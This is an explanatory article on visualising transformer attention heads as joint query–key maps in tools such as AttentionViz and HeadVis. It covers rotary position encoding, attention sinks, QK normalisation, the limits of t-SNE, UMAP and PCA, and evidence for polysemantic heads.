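Null attention, which goes to a sentence's first token, is easy to underestimate on such a map. First tokens receive most of the attention in many GPT-2 heads, but they make up only 4 percent of the key points because each of the 200 sentences has just one. The attention lines in AttentionViz help because they connect tokens that attend to each other. Users can also hide the first token and rescale the remaining weights.

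### Position in current models

BERT and GPT-2 add a position vector to each token at the input, so a head's queries and keys already contain any position information it uses. Most current language models use rotary position encoding instead. Each head splits its queries and keys into pairs of components, treats each pair as a point on a plane, and rotates it by an angle proportional to the token's position. The first pair typically turns by one radian (about 57 degrees) per token, and the last by about a ten-thousandth of that. Because queries and keys both rotate, the tokens' positions affect the score only through the distance between them.

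A joint map for a model that rotates queries and keys by position can use the vectors from before or after rotation. The unrotated vectors show what the head can match, but the distances between them don't reflect the tokens' positions. Suppose a query and a key are both (1, 0) in the fastest-rotating pair of dimensions, which turns by 1 radian per token. They coincide in these dimensions of the map wherever the tokens are. The pair contributes 1 to their dot product if they come from the same token, but cos 3, or −0.99, if they are three tokens apart.

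Rotated queries and keys give the dot products the model uses, but copies of the same word spread out according to their positions, so the map also depends on the length of the passages. Wertheimer, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Frayed RoPE and Long Inputs*, plotted one group of heads in Llama 3 8B with PCA. Without rotation, the queries and keys formed separate clusters. Rotation spread the clusters out slightly within the model's training context of about 8,000 tokens. At about 65,000 tokens, they overlapped completely in the same projection.

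The key shift is safe only after rotation. Adding v to every key before rotation means each copy of v turns by a different angle, so it no longer adds the same amount to every score. For example, if the query and v are both (1, 0) in the fastest-rotating pair of dimensions, the scores for keys zero, one and two tokens back change by 1, 0.54 and −0.42. Because these amounts differ, they don't cancel in the softmax, and the attention weights change.

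Rotary encoding makes the map less arbitrary. *Functional Equivalence in Attention* (Tran, Bui and colleagues, 2026) proves that, apart from exceptional cases, M can only rotate and rescale each pair of components separately. A head in Llama 3 8B has 128 components, so this leaves 128 free numbers instead of 128 × 128 = 16,384. *Same Function, Different Gradients* (2026) confirms that the scaling step in AttentionViz is still allowed. Dividing only the keys' fourth component by ten is no longer allowed, because the third and fourth components form a pair and must be scaled by the same factor.

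### Shared keys and separate clouds

Many current models also use grouped-query attention, in which several heads share keys. In Llama 3 8B, four heads with different queries use the same set of keys. One could draw four maps, each with its own copy of the keys, and adjust them separately. A single map of the whole group would show more directly how the heads divide up the keys, but as *Same Function, Different Trajectory* points out, the group can have only one scale factor for its shared keys. It can also have only one key shift, so the keys can't be centred on all four sets of queries unless those sets have the same average.

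Yeh and colleagues saw the gap between queries and keys only in some heads, but it seems to be normal in current models. Wertheimer and colleagues measured angles in Llama 3 8B, Gemma 7B and OLMo 7B. Before rotation, a head's queries mostly point in similar directions, and so do its keys. But the two groups tend to point away from each other, and the average dot product between them is negative. In Llama 3, a single direction accounts for more than 75 percent of the squared length of a typical set of queries or keys.

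*KeyDiff* (2025) also reports that the average query and the average key point in opposing directions in every head examined. *CSAttention* (Song, Peng and colleagues, 2026) and *Inference-time sparse attention with asymmetric indexing* (2025) each plot a Llama head with PCA and show clearly different distributions for queries and keys. These papers aim to process long texts with fewer computing resources. The mismatch matters for that goal because an index built only from keys can be unreliable when a query is used to search it.

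On an unadjusted PCA map, the most prominent feature may therefore be the gap between the clouds. The gap has little bearing on which keys a query prefers, because the average key adds the same amount to all of a query's scores. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (Lee, Belinkov and colleagues, 2026) studied heads in Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 3 4B that pick out the items of a requested category from a list. Even when only the few dimensions related to category were plotted, the first principal component still separated queries from keys. In the second and third components, queries for fruit lined up with the keys of fruits, and the other categories followed the same pattern.

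Shifting the keys to close the gap can create a different problem. According to Wertheimer and colleagues, the key of the first token is unusually short, so it lies near the origin, between the two clouds. Its dot product with a typical query is about zero, while those of the other keys are negative, which makes it the sink. For example, suppose a head has a single component, with all queries at 3, ordinary keys at −2 and the sink key at 0. The scores are −6 for the ordinary keys and 0 for the sink, so the sink gets about 400 times as much attention as any other key. Shifting the keys by 5 puts the ordinary keys on top of the queries and moves the sink to 5. The attention hasn't changed, but the sink, which receives nearly all of it, is now the key furthest from the queries.

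HeadVis avoids the alignment problem by plotting queries, keys and outputs separately. Luger and colleagues collect the pairs of tokens for which a head writes the most and run PCA on each of the three sets of vectors. Separate plots don't directly show which queries lie near which keys, and the choice of M still affects the query and key plots. Luger and colleagues also warn that the directions with the most variance may not affect the scores. For example, the three example keys vary most in the fourth component, but the query is zero there, so this variation doesn't change their scores.

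## What the shapes in the map have shown

Distances on a joint map are approximate, but some heads produce shapes that are easy to recognise. Yeh and colleagues used AttentionViz to look for such shapes in BERT, GPT-2 and vision transformers, then checked most of those they found against the attention in individual sentences or images.

### Views, colours and search

AttentionViz has three linked views. Matrix View is the grid of maps, Single View enlarges one of them, and Sentence View, or Image View for vision models, shows the attention within one input. In Image View, the user selects a patch and sees a heatmap of where it attends. The tool can also draw an arrow from each patch to the one it attends to most, or show every connection with a weight above 0.1.

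Colour helps users work out what a shape encodes. For text, one scheme divides each token's position by the length of its sentence, giving a smooth scale from light at the start to dark at the end. Another colours tokens by the remainder after dividing their position by five, so the first, sixth and eleventh tokens share a colour, with darker shades for queries than for keys. In a head that attends to the next token, dark points of one colour should lie beside light points of the next colour. The smooth scale can't show this, because neighbouring positions look almost the same. Users can also colour image patches by row or column.

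Searching for a word such as "april" in Matrix View highlights it in every map. The copies of the word should lie together if a head's vectors depend mainly on the word, and be scattered if they depend mainly on position, because the word appears in different places in different sentences. For images, users search for objects such as "dog", using labels from a separate model that identifies what each patch contains.

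### Spirals, clumps and clusters in BERT

Several t-SNE maps in BERT's layer 3 are spirals. Colouring head 9's map by position showed that tokens run from the outside of the spiral to the inside in sentence order. Sentence View confirmed that the head attends to the next token.

The head's vectors would form a curve if they depend mainly on position and change gradually from one position to the next. The fifth tokens of all 200 sentences would then land close together, with the sixth tokens a little further along. For the head to attend to the next token, the queries from position 5 have to lie near the keys from position 6. Yeh and colleagues connect the spiral to the position vectors of the original transformer, which follow a helix-like curve. But BERT learns its position vectors, so training must have produced a similar curve.

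Other maps consist of many small clumps. The five-colour scheme showed that the clumps also reflect position. Heads with these maps often attend to a single neighbouring position more selectively than heads with spirals do. One example is layer 2, head 0, which appears to be the next-word head that Vig examined in the neuron view. It uses many neurons to separate positions, which may be why the positions form clumps instead of a continuous curve.

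In a third group of maps, the queries and keys overlap heavily. Tokens in these heads typically attend to themselves and to other copies of the same word. In layer 2, head 6, words with related meanings are also close together. The evidence that related words attend to each other is weaker than the evidence for the spirals, because it rests largely on how close the words are on the map.

Search results were scattered in heads with spirals or clumps, and formed one cluster in heads where tokens attend to themselves. Yeh and colleagues therefore suggest using search to classify heads whose maps have no distinctive shape. Under this rule, a few clusters of results point to a semantic head, and scattered results to a positional one. They don't report how often the rule is right, but one could check it against the previous-token score or a similar metric. The choice of word also matters. "However"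 often begins a sentence, so its copies could lie together even in a purely positional head.

Two other BERT heads may do something like induction. In layer 9, head 9, a token attends to the token after another copy of itself, and in layer 8, head 2, it attends to the token before another copy. BERT reads in both directions, so the other copy can also come later in the text. These observations are tentative and need more testing.

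### The sandwich

Most shapes looked much the same whichever text went into the model, but one appeared only with a dataset for textual entailment, the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another. Each input in this dataset contains two sentences. In some of BERT's later layers, such as in layer 8, head 9, the queries and keys formed stacked bands, with those from the start of the text at the top, followed by those from the end in reverse order.

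In Sentence View, the start, middle and end of the text received the most attention, and queries mostly attended within their own sentence. Yeh and colleagues concluded that these heads can find the midpoint of a text and tell its sentences apart, much as the entailment task requires.

The connection with the task is doubtful because they used BERT as Google released it, without further training on entailment. The two-sentence format seems a more likely cause, and pairs of unrelated sentences would test this. BERT also puts special tokens at the start, middle and end (an opening token, then a separator after each sentence), so some of this pattern could be null attention. Hiding the special tokens in Sentence View would help settle this.

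### Colour, angle and position in images

The vision findings come mostly from ViT-32.

| Shape of the map | Reading | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Grey patches in order of brightness | The head matches brightness | Patches attend most to equally bright ones, wherever they are in the image |
| Coloured patches in order of hue | The head matches colour | Patches attend most to those of the same colour, wherever they are |
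| Patches sorted by frequency along one axis and angle along the other | The head matches line patterns | In images of concentric circles, patches attend to others with similar curvature |
| Small clusters from one row and adjacent columns, in layer 1 | The head attends to a neighbour | The arrows in Image View point to the patch on the left |
| Large clusters from whole rows, in layer 4 | The head attends along a row | The arrows run along the row in both directions |
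| Scattered pairs, each with one patch's query and key | The head attends only to the same patch | The heatmap agrees, and the query and key weights have a correlation of 0.94 |

For the first three findings, Yeh and colleagues made test images of colour gradients, brightness gradients and wave patterns. A brightness gradient contains little except brightness, so even a head that compares patches in many ways would sort them by brightness. The heatmaps can't rule this out if they come from the same images. A narrow text corpus creates the same problem. One expert whom Yeh and colleagues interviewed proposed a more demanding test, which was to put the same striped patch in pictures of a zebra and an umbrella and see whether the attention changes.

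Colouring by row and column revealed four heads in layers 1 and 2 that attend to the nearest patch to the left, right, above or below. In layers 3 and 4, similar heads attend to all the patches in the same row or column. Earlier research had shown that attention reaches further in deeper layers. The maps showed that it often spreads along rows and columns, whereas a convolutional network, the older design for image recognition, processes an image through square windows.

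The head that attends only to the same patch is layer 0, head 8. The evidence for it is the strongest because it comes from the weights, which don't depend on the map or the choice of images. If the query and key matrices were identical, each patch's query would equal its key, and the patch's score with itself would depend on the squared length of that vector. Only a longer key pointing in a similar direction could score higher. But a low correlation between the two matrices would not have ruled out this behaviour, because a change of coordinates can make them look different without affecting the scores.

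This head moves no information between patches. Another expert suggested that such findings could guide pruning, the removal of unnecessary parts of a model. But the head can still transform each patch's own vector, so one would have to check its value and output matrices before removing it.

*Bi-Orthogonal Factor Decomposition for Vision Transformers* (2026) uses 5,000 images, compared with ten for the ViT-32 maps, to test whether vision heads specialise in position or content. The method averages the vector at each patch position over all the images. The positional part is the difference between this average and the overall average, and the content part is the difference between the vector in a particular image and the average for its position. For example, suppose one component averages 2 overall and 3 in the top-left patch. If its value there is 3.5 in one image, the positional part is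 1 and the content part is 0.5.

The method then measures how much each pairing of parts contributes to the attention scores. It uses the product of the query and key matrices, so it avoids the arbitrary coordinates that affect joint maps. The paper applies it to a supervised vision transformer and to DINOv2, which learned from images without labels. In both models, some heads mainly match content with content, some match position with position, and others combine the two. Most of the interaction involves content, especially in deeper layers. This supports the distinction Yeh and colleagues drew from their maps, although many heads do both.

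### Unequal lengths and the first token in GPT-2

In GPT-2's early layers, the queries and keys of some heads stayed clearly apart even after the shift that aligns their averages. Colouring by length suggested that this was because heads with short queries tended to have long keys, and vice versa. The average differences between query and key length, 4.59 units in GPT-2 and 0.41 in BERT, may understate the gap because differences in opposite directions cancel. For example, a head whose queries are 10 units longer than its keys and another whose queries are 10 units shorter would average to zero.

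None of the experts could explain the gap in length between queries and keys. It need not affect what a head does, because rescaling the queries and keys can remove it without changing the scores. Some of the length may come from a component that all the keys share, which cancels out in the softmax. For example, the keys (10, 1) and (10, −1) both have a length of about 10, but a query can distinguish them only by the second component.

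Yeh and colleagues also noticed that many GPT-2 heads, especially in later layers, send most of their attention to the first token. Vig and Belinkov had reported this "null attention" in 2019, yet it surprised all the experts. Yeh and colleagues suggest that it may partly explain why researchers can prune most of a transformer's heads with little loss of performance.

Vector length is a poor guide to which token receives this attention. The first token's key is usually short, but *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* (2024) found that it points in a similar direction to the queries. *SinkRouter* (2026) includes a PCA plot of keys in which the first-token keys form a small, separate group. This group contains the keys that most queries attend to by default, though it could be mistaken for a positional clump like those in the BERT maps.

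### Vector lengths and training stability

Yeh and colleagues mention that, after they had found the gap, a paper on a very large vision transformer attributed serious training instability to uncontrolled query and key lengths. *Large Language Models without QK-Normalization* (Tao, Qiao and colleagues, 2026) helps explain how this happens by distinguishing the effects of the two lengths. A longer query multiplies all its scores and so concentrates its attention, while a longer key changes one token's scores with every query.

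In the example from the first section, the largest attention weight is 0.67. Doubling the length of the query raises it to 0.87, and doubling the length of the keys as well raises it to 0.98. If both lengths keep growing during training, nearly all the attention goes to one token and learning can become unstable.

Govindarajan, Sidén and colleagues (2026), in *QUEST*, describe how growth in the lengths of queries and keys can reinforce itself. The update to a query depends on the keys, so long keys cause large changes to the queries, and vice versa. They trained a small transformer to find the one vector in a sequence that came from a different distribution. In about half of the training examples, that vector also resembled a fixed pattern, which offered a shortcut. In failed runs, the keys that matched this pattern kept getting longer, and the model learned only the shortcut. When they fixed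 only the length of the keys, 58 percent of runs found the general solution. When they fixed both lengths, almost none did, because the length of the unusual vector was itself a clue.

The danger comes from the product of the two lengths, so a stable gap between them, like GPT-2's, is a separate issue, though it could still influence later training. In *Same Function, Different Trajectory*, researchers rescaled pairs of matrices in a partly trained model of 124 million parameters. This barely changed its loss at first, but after further training its perplexity, a measure of prediction error, was 3.78 higher than the original's. They also rescaled pairs outside the query–key circuit, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the query–key gap. Rebalancing made little difference when the researchers had not created an imbalance, which suggests that gaps arising naturally may do little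 harm.

The usual remedy for growing scores is QK normalisation, which rescales queries and keys to a standard length before the model compares them. *Controlling changes to attention logits* (2025) lists several alternatives, including limiting the scores directly and shrinking the weights when scores pass a threshold. According to Tao and colleagues, recent models such as OLMo 3 and Qwen 3 use QK normalisation.

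Normalisation doesn't always stop the growth completely, because models often multiply the normalised vectors by learned factors. In *QK-Normed MLA* (2026), the largest score rose slowly and then levelled off. But *NVIDIA Kumo Tabular* (2026) reports that the learned factors kept growing in a model for data in tables, so the developers removed them. Normalising a whole layer at once can also let a few heads dominate. *NCP-ArchPreview Technical Report* (2026) found this with OLMo 3's layer-wise method, apparently because of how the method interacted with the Muon training algorithm. Normalising each head separately prevented it.

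Normalisation also removes information that a model could use. In models with 190 million parameters, Tao and colleagues swapped the lengths of keys at the same position in different texts, while keeping the keys' directions. The loss rose by 0.188 in the standard model, which was clearly using key length for its predictions, but by only 0.00012 in the model with QK normalisation.

In a model that normalises each head without learned factors, all queries have one length and all keys another, so distance in a joint map follows the dot product exactly before the reduction to two dimensions, and colouring by length reveals nothing. Without normalisation, lengths may vary a lot. *Sparse Attention as a Range Searching Problem* (2026) found that key lengths in Qwen2.5-7B varied widely within each layer and were typically larger in deeper layers, though only on one short text. But *KeyDiff* reports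 similar lengths for most keys and queries in the models it examined, so the spread is worth checking in each model.

### Maps of newer models

BERT's spirals don't carry over directly to models with rotary position encoding. *Demystifying the Slash Pattern in Attention* (2026) studied heads in such models that attend a fixed distance back. The rotation produces most of this attention pattern. Before rotation, the heads' queries are nearly identical across tokens, and so are their keys. A map of the unrotated vectors would therefore show two compact groups instead of a curve.

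Compact groups are not a reliable sign of a positional head either. *TriAttention* (2026) measures concentration by dividing the length of the average query by the average length of the queries. The queries (3, 4) and (4, 3) give 4.95 / 5 = 0.99, while two opposite queries of equal length give 0. In Qwen3-8B, most heads had values close to 1 before rotation. So a head can have tightly grouped queries and still respond to content through the small differences between them.

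Curves appear in some maps of Llama 3 8B. *ReAttention* (2024) used t-SNE to plot the queries and keys of a long text, and found that they traced a continuous path through it, which was clearer after rotation. The maps show that position affects the vectors, but not which heads rely on it, because each map combines all the heads in a layer.

Lee and colleagues produced more specific maps by plotting only the few dimensions related to a chosen property. Besides the heads that pick out categories such as fruit, they studied prompts that place nine objects in lettered boxes and then ask where one of them is. Queries and keys lined up by the order in which the objects appeared in one set of dimensions, and by the object itself in another. They then swapped these parts of the keys between two boxes. Swapping either part moved some of the attention to the other box, and swapping both moved most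 of it, while swapping random dimensions had almost no effect. These results are better evidence than agreement with an attention display, because they show that the mapped dimensions help determine the attention.

A joint map has also led to changes in a model. In *Activating Self-Attention for Multi-Scene Absolute Pose Regression*, Lee, Kim and Heo (2024) studied a transformer that estimates a camera's position and orientation from a photograph. Removing self-attention from its image encoder hardly affected performance, and the average position error outdoors even fell, from 1.28 to 1.21 metres. Their maps showed the queries in one region and almost all the keys in another, with a few keys among the queries. Nearly all patches attended to those few keys.

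Lee, Kim and Heo added a training penalty for the distance between the average query and the average key, and replaced the learned position vectors with fixed ones. Together, these changes reduced the outdoor errors from 1.28 metres and 2.73 degrees to 1.19 metres and 2.29 degrees. But this distance can't have made attention collapse, because moving all the keys by the same amount leaves the attention weights unchanged. The few keys that stood apart from the rest are a more likely cause. The penalty may have helped by changing the weights in other ways, and the new position vectors may account for some of the improvement.

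### Evidence from seven experts

Yeh and colleagues interviewed five machine learning researchers about their needs before designing the tool. Only four people evaluated the finished version. They were two of the original five, an interpretability researcher, and a doctoral student in vision science. Each saw a demonstration and some of the findings before giving an opinion.

Several of the four interviewees considered Matrix View the most novel and valuable part of the tool. The vision scientist said small visualisations are easy to code yourself, but it gets much harder with more data. The interpretability researcher liked being able to compare heads without adjusting the settings of each plot. All four were enthusiastic about the search across heads. Two noticed on their own that GPT-2 attends to the first token, which is probably the best evidence from the interviews that the tool helps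 people find things.

Experts disagreed about the tool's complexity. One called it very usable compared with other tools, while the interpretability researcher worried that showing every head and feature might be overwhelming and asked for a summary. The vision scientist wanted a quicker way to label heads and thought people would want to add their own images. Another expert liked the spirals but wondered how far to trust shapes produced by t-SNE and UMAP.

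Yeh and colleagues did not run a controlled comparison of people doing the same tasks with AttentionViz and with a tool such as BertViz. The interviews therefore can't show whether joint maps help people reach faster or more accurate conclusions, and the demonstrations may have influenced what the experts noticed and praised.

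## Deciding whether a head does one thing or several

Researchers call a head polysemantic if it carries out several unrelated behaviours. A single description of such a head will be wrong on much of the text it processes. Kadem and Zheng point out that switching the head off disrupts all its functions at once, which shows that the head is important but doesn't show what it does. Clusters in a plot of the head's vectors are often an early sign of polysemanticity, but projecting the vectors to two or three dimensions can create, exaggerate or hide clusters.

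### What t-SNE preserves

t-SNE first turns distances into neighbour probabilities. If d is the distance between points i and j, the probability that i picks j as a neighbour is

p(j|i) = exp(−d² / 2σᵢ²) / (the sum of the same expression over all points other than i)

The method chooses σᵢ separately for each point, smaller in dense regions and larger in sparse ones, so that every point has about the same effective number of neighbours. The user sets this number, called the perplexity. t-SNE then moves the points on a plane until their distances there give similar probabilities.

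Because σᵢ adapts to the local density, the size of a cluster on the map is a poor guide to its spread in the original data. In *How to Use t-SNE Effectively*, Wattenberg, Viégas and Johnson (2016) mapped two clusters, one ten times as spread out as the other, and the two came out about the same size. Gaps between clusters are also unreliable. With three clusters of 50 points, one pair five times as far apart as another, a perplexity of 50 showed the difference, but lower values made the clusters look equally spaced. With 200 points in each cluster, none of the perplexities they tried reproduced the spacing well.

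t-SNE can even find clusters in noise. At a perplexity of 2, 500 random points in 100 dimensions formed distinct clumps. The clumps in AttentionViz's maps of BERT are probably real, because random clumps would mix tokens from different positions, and these sorted them.

*t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably* (Bergam, Snoeck and Verma, 2025) shows that you can't tell from a t-SNE map how strong a clustering is. Adding a constant to every squared distance multiplies the top and bottom of the formula above by the same factor, so the probabilities don't change. Adding a constant to all of a query's scores leaves the softmax unchanged for the same reason. In this example, points in the same cluster start at distance 1 and points in different clusters at distance 3.

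| | Original data | 100 added to every squared distance |
|---|---|---|
| Squared distance within a cluster | 1 | 101 |
| Squared distance between clusters | 9 | 109 |
| Distance within a cluster | 1 | 10.05 |
| Distance between clusters | 3 | 10.44 |
| Silhouette score | 0.67 | 0.04 |

The silhouette score is the difference between the two distances divided by the larger one, so a score near 0 means little separation. Both datasets give the same t-SNE maps at every perplexity. Random variation in many dimensions has a similar effect, because it adds roughly the same amount to all squared distances. The clusters here aren't an artefact of t-SNE, since each point's nearest neighbours are the same in both datasets. But a slight difference between two groups of queries could look like two separate behaviours.

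t-SNE can also hide clusters. Bergam and colleagues took 400 points from two clusters in 2,000 dimensions, which t-SNE separated clearly, and added a single point at the centre. The clusters disappeared from the map, while a PCA plot hardly changed. In so many dimensions, the central point is closer to most points than they are to one another, so it becomes their nearest neighbour. Attention sinks might cause a milder version of this problem in models like Llama 3, where the first token's key lies between the queries and the other keys, so it would be worth making one map without the first tokens.

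t-SNE can hide rare behaviours too, because it draws outliers close to the other points. In a sample of 5,050 financial records that included 50 cases of fraud, PCA separated most of the fraudulent cases from the rest, but t-SNE mixed them in.

### UMAP and PCA

UMAP is similar to t-SNE but pulls neighbours together more strongly, so its clusters are more compact and distinct. De Bodt, Diaz-Papkovich and colleagues (2025), in *Low-dimensional embeddings of high-dimensional data*, applied both methods to 485,900 paragraphs from Wikipedia. UMAP showed large, well-separated topics, while t-SNE emphasised smaller ones, such as individual countries. Counting clusters to estimate how many behaviours a head has could therefore give a different answer with each method. UMAP also has its own settings, including the number of neighbours and the minimum distance between points. In Bergam and colleagues'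 tests, UMAP also drew weakly clustered data as distinct clusters, though adding a single point affected it less than t-SNE.

PCA is linear and doesn't exaggerate clusters in this way, but it shows only the directions in which the vectors vary most. If the keys form two clusters along a direction that has no effect on the scores, like the fourth component in the worked example, the head treats both clusters alike.

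A plot can also make a head that does two things look as if it does one. Suppose a head's keys are near +1 in one component for one behaviour and near −1 for another, and vary at random with a standard deviation of 5 in three other components. A three-dimensional PCA plot would show the random variation, and the two behaviours would overlap completely. De Bodt and colleagues give an example from human genetics, in which one group of people overlapped with others in the first two components but separated in the third. *A Critical Analysis of the Usage of Dimensionality Reduction in Four Domains* (2025) reports that analysts often use PCA to identify clusters, although it is poorly suited to this.

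### How much of the structure survives

Biologists, who use these maps to sort cells into types, disagree about how much they can learn from them. Chari and Pachter (2023), in *The specious art of single-cell genomics*, compared each cell's 30 nearest neighbours before and after projection. The average Jaccard distance between the two sets was above 0.7, which corresponds to fewer than 14 shared neighbours. They also trained a network to arrange the cells in the shape of an elephant. The elephant roughly matched or beat t-SNE and UMAP on two measures of how well a map preserves distances. They concluded that such maps do more harm than good in exploratory work.

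Lause, Berens and Kobak (2024), in *The art of seeing the elephant in the room*, reproduced these results but thought the measures tested the wrong thing. They agreed that no method's map kept even 40 percent of the exact neighbours. But with t-SNE and UMAP, a cell's neighbours on the map indicated its type correctly more than 90 percent of the time, compared with less than 62 percent for two-dimensional PCA and the elephant. The cell types came from clustering, which could have favoured t-SNE and UMAP, but simulated data with known types led to the same conclusion.

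For attention heads, this suggests that a point's neighbours on a t-SNE or UMAP map are often the same type as the point, even if they aren't its closest neighbours in the full space. But someone studying an unfamiliar head usually has no list of types to check against, as the biologists did. Both sides in the dispute advise against quantitative analysis of the two-dimensional coordinates, and Lause and colleagues recommend checking any finding in the original data.

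### Five checks on a cluster

The easiest check is to repeat the projection with new random seeds and settings. When Wattenberg and colleagues ran t-SNE five times on points along a knotted loop, a perplexity of 2 gave a circle twice and broken shapes three times. At a perplexity of 50, all five results were nearly identical. Users can't rerun the ready-made maps in AttentionViz, but they can compare the t-SNE, UMAP and PCA versions. A cluster that appears every time may still be much weaker than it looks, since Bergam and colleagues' weakly clustered data give the same maps however often one repeats the projection.

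The next step is to measure how well the map preserves neighbours. A common measure is the proportion of each point's ten nearest neighbours in the full space that are also among its ten nearest on the map. Software such as the package in *Interactive visualization of metric distortion in nonlinear data embeddings* can help locate the distorted regions. De Bodt and colleagues warn that these measures are better for comparing maps than for judging one, because nobody knows the best score a given dataset allows. For a joint map, it would make more sense to count how many of a query's ten highest-scoring keys are among the ten keys nearest to it on the map, since the map is meant to reflect scores.

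If the map seems reasonable, one can check its clusters by running a clustering algorithm on all 64 components and comparing the resulting groups with those on the map. The result still depends partly on the arbitrary coordinates of the queries and keys, unless the distances are based on scores, as in *ClusterAttention*.

Colour can then help determine what the clusters represent, provided the colouring rules are written before looking at the plot. Almost any group of tokens has something in common, so a label chosen after looking at a cluster will usually seem to fit. With a rule written beforehand, such as "the key is a newline", the coloured points could turn out to be scattered across the map, which would suggest that the rule doesn't explain the clusters.

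The last check is to repeat the analysis on another corpus. This can reveal shapes that depend on the input, such as the "sandwich" that Yeh and colleagues saw only with pairs of sentences. It also guards against the interpretability illusion that a narrow corpus can produce.

A cluster that passes all five checks is a real group of vectors. Whether it is also a separate behaviour depends on where the head attends and what it writes.

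### Three behaviours in one head

Luger and colleagues found an unusually clear case in Claude Haiku 3.5. Earlier research had identified an early-layer head that helps the model work out how wide the current line of text is. When they looked at the head's examples in HeadVis, they found it doing three things:

- **Newlines:** it attends from a newline to the previous newline. This is the line-width behaviour, which relies on heads in the previous layer that count characters.
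- **Years:** the tokeniser splits years from 1000 to 1999 in two, so 1776 becomes "1" and "776". The head attends from "776" to "1".
- **Long words:** the tokeniser also splits words such as "interpretability" into "interpret" and "ability", and the head often attends from the second piece to the first.

These behaviours look different to a reader, but the head might treat them alike, because different tokens can have similar queries and keys. To check, Luger and colleagues used HeadVis's separate PCA plots of queries, keys and outputs, which cover the pairs of tokens with the largest outputs. They left out the values because each output is a fixed linear map of the value, scaled by the attention weight. They coloured the points by rules that didn't depend on the PCA. A pair counted as a year if the key was "1" and the query was a three-digit number right after it.

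All three plots separated the behaviours into distinct clusters within the first few components. Most further examples in HeadVis also fitted one of the three behaviours, and Luger and colleagues were fairly confident that the head is polysemantic.

The outputs are probably the best evidence of the three. Newlines and the digit "1" are such different tokens that their keys might well separate even in a head with only one behaviour. The separation in the outputs shows that the head also writes different information in the three cases. This isn't conclusive, because a head that copies repeated words would write something different for each word, and most people would still call that one behaviour.

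Selecting the strongest pairs may also make the clusters look more distinct. If intermediate cases had weaker outputs, the selection would remove them and leave a gap. Plotting a random sample of pairs as well would show whether this had happened.

The number of behaviours also depends on how broadly one defines a behaviour. Years and long words could count as one behaviour, joining pieces that the tokeniser has separated, although their separate clusters suggest that the head distinguishes them. Newlines clearly do not fit with either, so the head seems to do at least two unrelated things under any reasonable definition.

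### The missing years

It is possible to recognise a head's behaviour without knowing its limits. Everything in HeadVis suggested that the head handles all years from 1000 to 1999. QK attributions, which split an attention score into contributions from pairs of features, matched a feature for "1" with a feature for the three-digit ending.

Luger and colleagues then varied only the year in a fixed prompt. The head attended strongly for the years 1000 to 1986, but not for 1987 to 1999. They don't explain the cut-off, and there had been no sign of it in the attention patterns or the attributions.

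The 13 missing years must be common in modern text, so the corpus probably contained many examples of the head failing to respond. But people look at a head's examples to find out what it does, and a year without strong attention doesn't stand out. The PCA plots couldn't have shown the gap either, because they included only pairs with large outputs. Varying one part of a prompt through its whole range is a simple way to find such limits, although testing a single prompt doesn't show that the limits are the same in other contexts.

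### A head without clusters

Luger and colleagues ran the same analysis on the middle-layer head linked to multiple-choice questions. This time the queries, keys and outputs each formed one continuous cloud.

A single cloud in the plot could mean the head does only one thing, but a head with many behaviours could produce the same picture. Suppose a head has 20 equally common behaviours, and the keys for each cluster around a direction at right angles to all the others. The differences between the clusters are then spread evenly over 19 dimensions, so a two-dimensional plot shows only about a tenth of them. With some random variation, the 20 groups could easily merge into one cloud. A head with three behaviours is much easier to recognise, because two dimensions are enough to show all the differences between three cluster centres.

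A single behaviour can also form more than one cluster. If a head copies names and numbers by the same rule, its outputs could form two clusters because names and numbers have different vectors. Luger and colleagues think the multiple-choice head most likely has one general behaviour, based on an analysis of its features, but they aren't fully convinced.

### Polysemanticity with and without superposition

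Neurons can also be polysemantic, but in a neuron this always involves superposition, in which a model represents more features than it has separate directions for, so features share directions. Luger and colleagues point out that polysemanticity in a head doesn't always involve superposition.

A feed-forward neuron writes to the residual stream in only one direction. Suppose that direction is (1, 2) and the neuron responds to both cats and cars. With an activation of 3, it writes (3, 6) in either case, so later layers need input from other neurons to distinguish the two. The features for cats and cars are then in superposition.

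A head in BERT or GPT-2 small can write in up to 64 directions. Using two of these directions, it could write (3, 0) when it links the parts of a year and (0, 3) when it measures a line. Later layers could distinguish these outputs without help from any other head, so the head would be polysemantic without superposition. If the head wrote both in the same direction, later layers could not distinguish them from its output alone, as with the neuron.

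Luger and colleagues haven't determined whether the line-width head's polysemanticity involves superposition. If it doesn't, the separate behaviours could all be found within that head, but if it does, a single behaviour may be spread over several heads, and studying one at a time would give an incomplete picture.

There is indirect evidence for superposition across heads. In *Progress on Attention*, Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) trained a model with 100,000 features to imitate attention layers in an 18-layer transformer. Each feature could combine the attention patterns of several heads. When they restricted each feature to a single head, the model needed two to four times as many active features to reach the same accuracy, and its features more often linked seemingly unrelated tokens. They considered these results moderate evidence for superposition.

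He and colleagues found units spread over several heads, which supports the same conclusion. But both results depend on the method used to break up the attention layer. In 2026, Luger and colleagues still knew of no confirmed example in a real language model of a behaviour that is hard to interpret in any single head but clear across a group.

### How common polysemantic heads are

The best-known estimate comes from *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders*, in which Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues examined all 144 heads of GPT-2 small. For each layer, they trained a sparse autoencoder on the joined outputs of its 12 heads.

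Each feature is a direction with 12 × 64 = 768 components, which split into 12 slices, one for each head. A head's share of a feature is the length of its slice divided by the sum of the slice lengths. In a layer with two heads, for example, a feature with slices (3, 4) and (0, 1) has slice lengths of 5 and 1, so the first head's share is 5/6, or 83 percent, and the second's is 17 percent.

Krzyzanowski read the ten features with the highest shares for every head. In 14 heads, all ten were closely related. The other 130, or about 90 percent, seemed to do at least two different things.

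Kissane and colleagues checked one of these heads, 10.2, without using the autoencoder. Its features suggested that it copies digits, as in "Image 2/8 … Image 5/8", and also helps complete the random characters in links to Twitter pictures. They wrote test examples for both tasks and switched off each head in layer 10 in turn. Switching off head 10.2 increased the prediction error most on both tasks. Since the tasks have little in common, this is fairly good evidence that the head has more than one role.

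The 90 percent figure is less certain because it depends on one person's judgement of which features are related. Ten features may look unrelated when they are examples of a more general rule, which would make the estimate too high. The multiple-choice head in Haiku 3.5 might fail such a test for this reason. A head whose top ten features are all related could also have another role further down the list, so the 14 heads are only candidates for having a single behaviour. The features are also imperfect, as people could interpret about 80 percent of them in random samples from GPT-2 small.

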